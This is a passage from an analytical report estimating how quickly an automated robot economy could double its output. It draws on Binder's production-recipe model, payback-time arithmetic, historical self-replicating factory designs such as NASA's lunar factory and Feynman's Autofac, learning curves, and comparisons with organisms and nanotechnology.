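Robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, so industries would save money by using more labor and less labor-saving equipment. In Binder's model, half of all industries cut their equipment per unit of output by more than half. But the model relies on studies of how companies respond to small wage changes, and Binder warns against taking its results too seriously when labor costs fall by over 90%.

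A robot economy could grow faster by using older production methods. If labor had been free, the US economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's. Companies have since replaced workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but requires more capital per unit of output. In Binder's example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers would suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery.

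To measure the gain, Binder had a computer choose the cheapest recipe from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for each of 97 comparable products. Each recipe uses suppliers from its own era, so a 1972 aluminum smelter uses 1972 builders and 1972 law firms, except that robots and computers always come from 2017. The computer mostly chose the oldest recipes for heavy industrial goods and the 1987 recipes for machinery.

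| Changes included | Growth rate λ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.68 | 12 months |
| No provision for human staff | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, plus old recipes for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| The first four changes, without old recipes | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| The first three changes, plus old recipes for all 97 products | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

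The last row leaves out the labor-intensive recipes because the old methods already capture their effect. It also relies on weaker comparisons, since Binder can compare electricity in kilowatt-hours and metal in tons, but most machinery only by inflation-adjusted sales.

Binder's central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, assuming full reinvestment. The savings behavior that lengthened Binder's earlier estimate from 1.2 to 2.2 years would lengthen this range to about 7 to 14 months. Binder didn't recalculate the effect of poorer ores for the new recipes.

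Even the highest figure, 1.84, would have to rise another 4.5-fold for the economy to double every month. These estimates assume emergency utilization, and in Part 1 running every plant every hour of the week made growth 1.6 times as fast. If that gain multiplied the others, the economy would double in just under three months. Nobody has tested the combination, and lags would offset some of the gain.

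### Free energy would not be enough

Even if the fast-copying solar design removed energy as the main limit, machine tools, steel and other capital goods would still limit growth. In Binder's test with free energy, the annual growth rate λ rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5, which corresponds to a doubling every five and a half months.

Binder's payback times for single industries count only each industry's own product. Machine tools pay back in 29 days and steel in 18, and neither figure would rule out monthly doubling. But the payback time of the whole economy is roughly the sum of the payback times of all its industries, and would be exactly that if every kind of capital took the same mix of inputs to make. A growth rate of 1.15 corresponds to a total payback time of 318 days, including 41 for oil and gas and 30 for electricity. Removing all energy inputs cuts the total by about 75 days,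 to 243.

For the economy to double every month, the total payback time could be only 44 days. Even if energy were free, everything else would have to pay back five and a half times as fast. A breakthrough in steel or robots alone would shorten the total by at most a few weeks.

Binder gives no estimate for machinery, robots or chips comparable to the one for solar power, because complex manufacturing is harder to work out from physical principles. Scarce EUV machines and slowly rising yields are further obstacles for chips. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for more studies that design a future technology in detail and state what they assume about AI. It could offer only one public example, Binder's solar power system.

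### Factories designed to copy themselves

Engineers have designed self-copying factories since the 1970s, mostly for the Moon, where bringing everything from Earth would cost too much. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* describes a 37-ton installation whose machine shop would copy itself, a chemical plant and an electromagnetic launcher in 90 days. In that time the chemical plant would produce about 8 tons of aluminum, 3 of iron and 12 of silicon, a total of 23 tons, so the shop could not copy all 37 tons from these materials alone. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the institute's workshops considered designs from 15 to 107 tons that doubled in 90 days, all only partly self-replicating.

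NASA's 1980 study aimed for a factory that could make a complete copy of itself in a year. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), devotes much of its chapter on replication to "closure", a factory's ability to supply all its own materials, parts and assembly methods. A lunar factory that achieved full closure by extracting all 84 elements in common industrial use would need 100 to 1,000 years per copy, because some are so rare that it would have to process enormous amounts of soil. A factory that copies itself in a year has to do without the rare elements or import them.

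Replication is easy at the opposite extreme, where almost everything is already supplied. Freitas and Gilbreath mention a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. A replication time therefore means little without a list of what comes from outside.

| Design | Mass | Time to copy itself |
|---|---|---|
| Space Studies Institute lunar plant (partial copy) | 37 tons | 90 days |
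| Lackner and Wendt's "auxons" | about 20 kg | 4.6 months |
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 year |
| Freitas's interstellar probe | 443 tons | 54 years |

NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, said in 1979 that the technology was available and that development would take "a decade or so". He left when the administration changed in 1981, and according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the new leadership chose not to fund the plan. These studies are still useful because they at least tried to list what a factory must make. Their times of three months to a year are closer to Binder's estimate than to Hanson's.

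### Building everything smaller

A smaller machine can work faster. If a cutting tool moves at the same speed but has a fifth as far to go, it finishes in a fifth of the time. Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) uses this principle in its design for the "Autofac", a 50-kilogram metal shed about a meter across that contains a small robot, a lathe, a milling machine and other tools at one-fifth of normal size.

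Feynman estimates that a machinist would take about a year to build another machine shop, and adjusts this in three steps. The smaller scale divides the time by five. Working day and night divides it by four. The robot is clumsier than a person, which doubles it. The result is

1 year × (1/5) × (1/4) × 2 = 0.1 years

or about five weeks. A full-size robot shop would need 25 weeks. On Feynman's figures, two years of copying would produce about 50,000 tons of Autofacs, compared with 100 tons of full-size shops. The owner could then have the small machines build larger ones.

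The Autofac is the only design here that comes close to monthly doubling, but it covers only the metalworking. Each copy needs steel and a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, which includes the electronics, copper wire, grinding wheels and insulation. Growing to a billion Autofacs in three years, as Feynman imagines, would take a billion starter packs from the outside economy. Every industry that supplies the packs would have to double its output every five weeks too.

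Some processes also don't shrink well. Small furnaces lose heat too quickly, and Feynman guesses that a steel mill would have to melt at least a cubic meter at a time, enough for 100 Autofacs. Smaller machines need motors that are larger in proportion to their size. A chip fab would gain little from shrinking, since much of a wafer's time goes to chemical and testing steps whose length doesn't depend on how far a tool travels.

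The one-year starting point is also uncertain. Feynman checked it with a professional machinist, but a commenter in another discussion guessed about five years, even without the electronics and other parts that a machine shop can't make. That estimate would lengthen the Autofac's time from five weeks to six months. Another commenter described a company that had spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining fully. Operators still had to change worn cutting tools and clear tangled metal shavings, sometimes every 15 minutes. Feynman thinks a robot could learn these tasks. The commenter largely agreed that metalworking could be automated, but thought that making chips, plastics, lubricants and furnace linings would be a far larger job.

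In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle fit replication time to mass for 126 species and nine machine designs. Their trendline is

t = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4)

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. A 50-kilogram machine on this line would take 18 months to copy itself, 15 times as long as Feynman estimates. One that took a month would weigh about half a gram. But nearly all the data points are organisms, and NASA's lunar factory is itself ten times faster than the line, so the fit is a weak reason to reject the Autofac.

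### Learning from production

Manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar use this to argue that doubling times would keep falling after the first year or so. In the Forethought note, they expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles.

Going from yearly to monthly doubling takes about 3.6 doublings of the growth rate. If it rises smoothly with the number of robots:

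| Robot doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time from yearly to monthly doubling | Increase in robots on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 years | 12-fold |
| 3 | 4 years | 1,700-fold |
| 5 | 6.6 years | 250,000-fold |

Todd estimates that robot costs fall 20% with each doubling of production. At that rate, costs would halve every 3.1 doublings, near the middle of this range. In other fields, the number of doublings needed to halve costs varies from 0.2 for computer chips to as many as 10 in farming. A reader of the note suggested that superintelligent AI might learn more from each doubling than people do, which is possible, but nobody has any data on it.

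If learning were slow, the economy would run into limits on its size. Binder's solar panels could supply about 333 times today's energy use if they covered all land. If energy use grew in step with the number of robots, the growth rate would have to double at least once every 2.3 robot doublings for the economy to reach monthly doubling before it hit that limit. This requirement is a little too strict, because robots start from such small numbers that their first several doublings would hardly affect total energy use.

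The larger problem is that robots make up only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix, so making them cheaper is not enough. Construction and machinery together make up more than a third, so the learning would also have to spread to buildings, machine tools and metals. American industry has gained seven decades of production experience since 1947, yet the growth rate it could reach with free labor has more than halved. Companies were learning to save labor during that time. In an automated economy they would try to save capital instead and might do much better, but past learning curves for prices don't show how much.

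### Organisms and nanotechnology

Some organisms multiply fast enough to make weekly or daily doubling seem possible. Fruit fly populations can double in days. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, doubles its mass in about 1.3 to 4.5 days, and the fastest algae double every couple of hours. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling. They expect three phases: people working under AI direction, then machines that reproduce without people, and finally atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble products atom by atom.

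Some organisms double in days, so no law of physics forbids a self-copying system from growing that fast. Epoch AI nevertheless considers such growth rates weak evidence about an AI economy, because the answer depends on which comparison is chosen. Oak trees also copy themselves, for example, but much more slowly.

Organisms also have an easier job. A fruit fly eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made. Duckweed makes its own food, but it takes carbon from the air and dissolved minerals from water, so it doesn't have to crush or smelt rock. It also doesn't make chips. Binder adds that algae can't generate electricity, hold a large rigid structure together or send power over long distances.

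A commenter on the Forethought note estimated that industrial equipment takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram to make and runs on about 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. If all that power went into making more equipment, a kilogram of machinery would take four months to three years to make another. For an animal turning food into its own body, the energy needed is closer to 1 megajoule per kilogram. At 100 megajoules, monthly doubling would require machines that run on about 26 watts per kilogram, averaged over the whole economy. The Autofac is designed to use 60 watts per kilogram, so this seems achievable for machine tools, but it would be hard for buildings, which use little power for their weight.

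Nanotechnology might allow far faster copying. Freitas and Merkle give about 1,000 seconds per copy for machines that build with nanoscale tools. At that rate, twenty doublings would take less than six hours. However, one of their own designs would copy itself at least a thousand times more slowly than organisms of the same size seem to, though still at least ten times faster than conventional industrial machinery. They also warn that replication time depends on much more than size, including how many parts a machine has and how much of the work outside systems do for it.

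Binder estimates that even a nanotechnology economy would take weeks to double its energy supply if it stored power overnight and sent it across the country. If every process could run where the sunlight fell, energy constraints would allow the economy to double in several days. But it would first have to develop the nanoscale machines using ordinary factories, with their ordinary doubling times.
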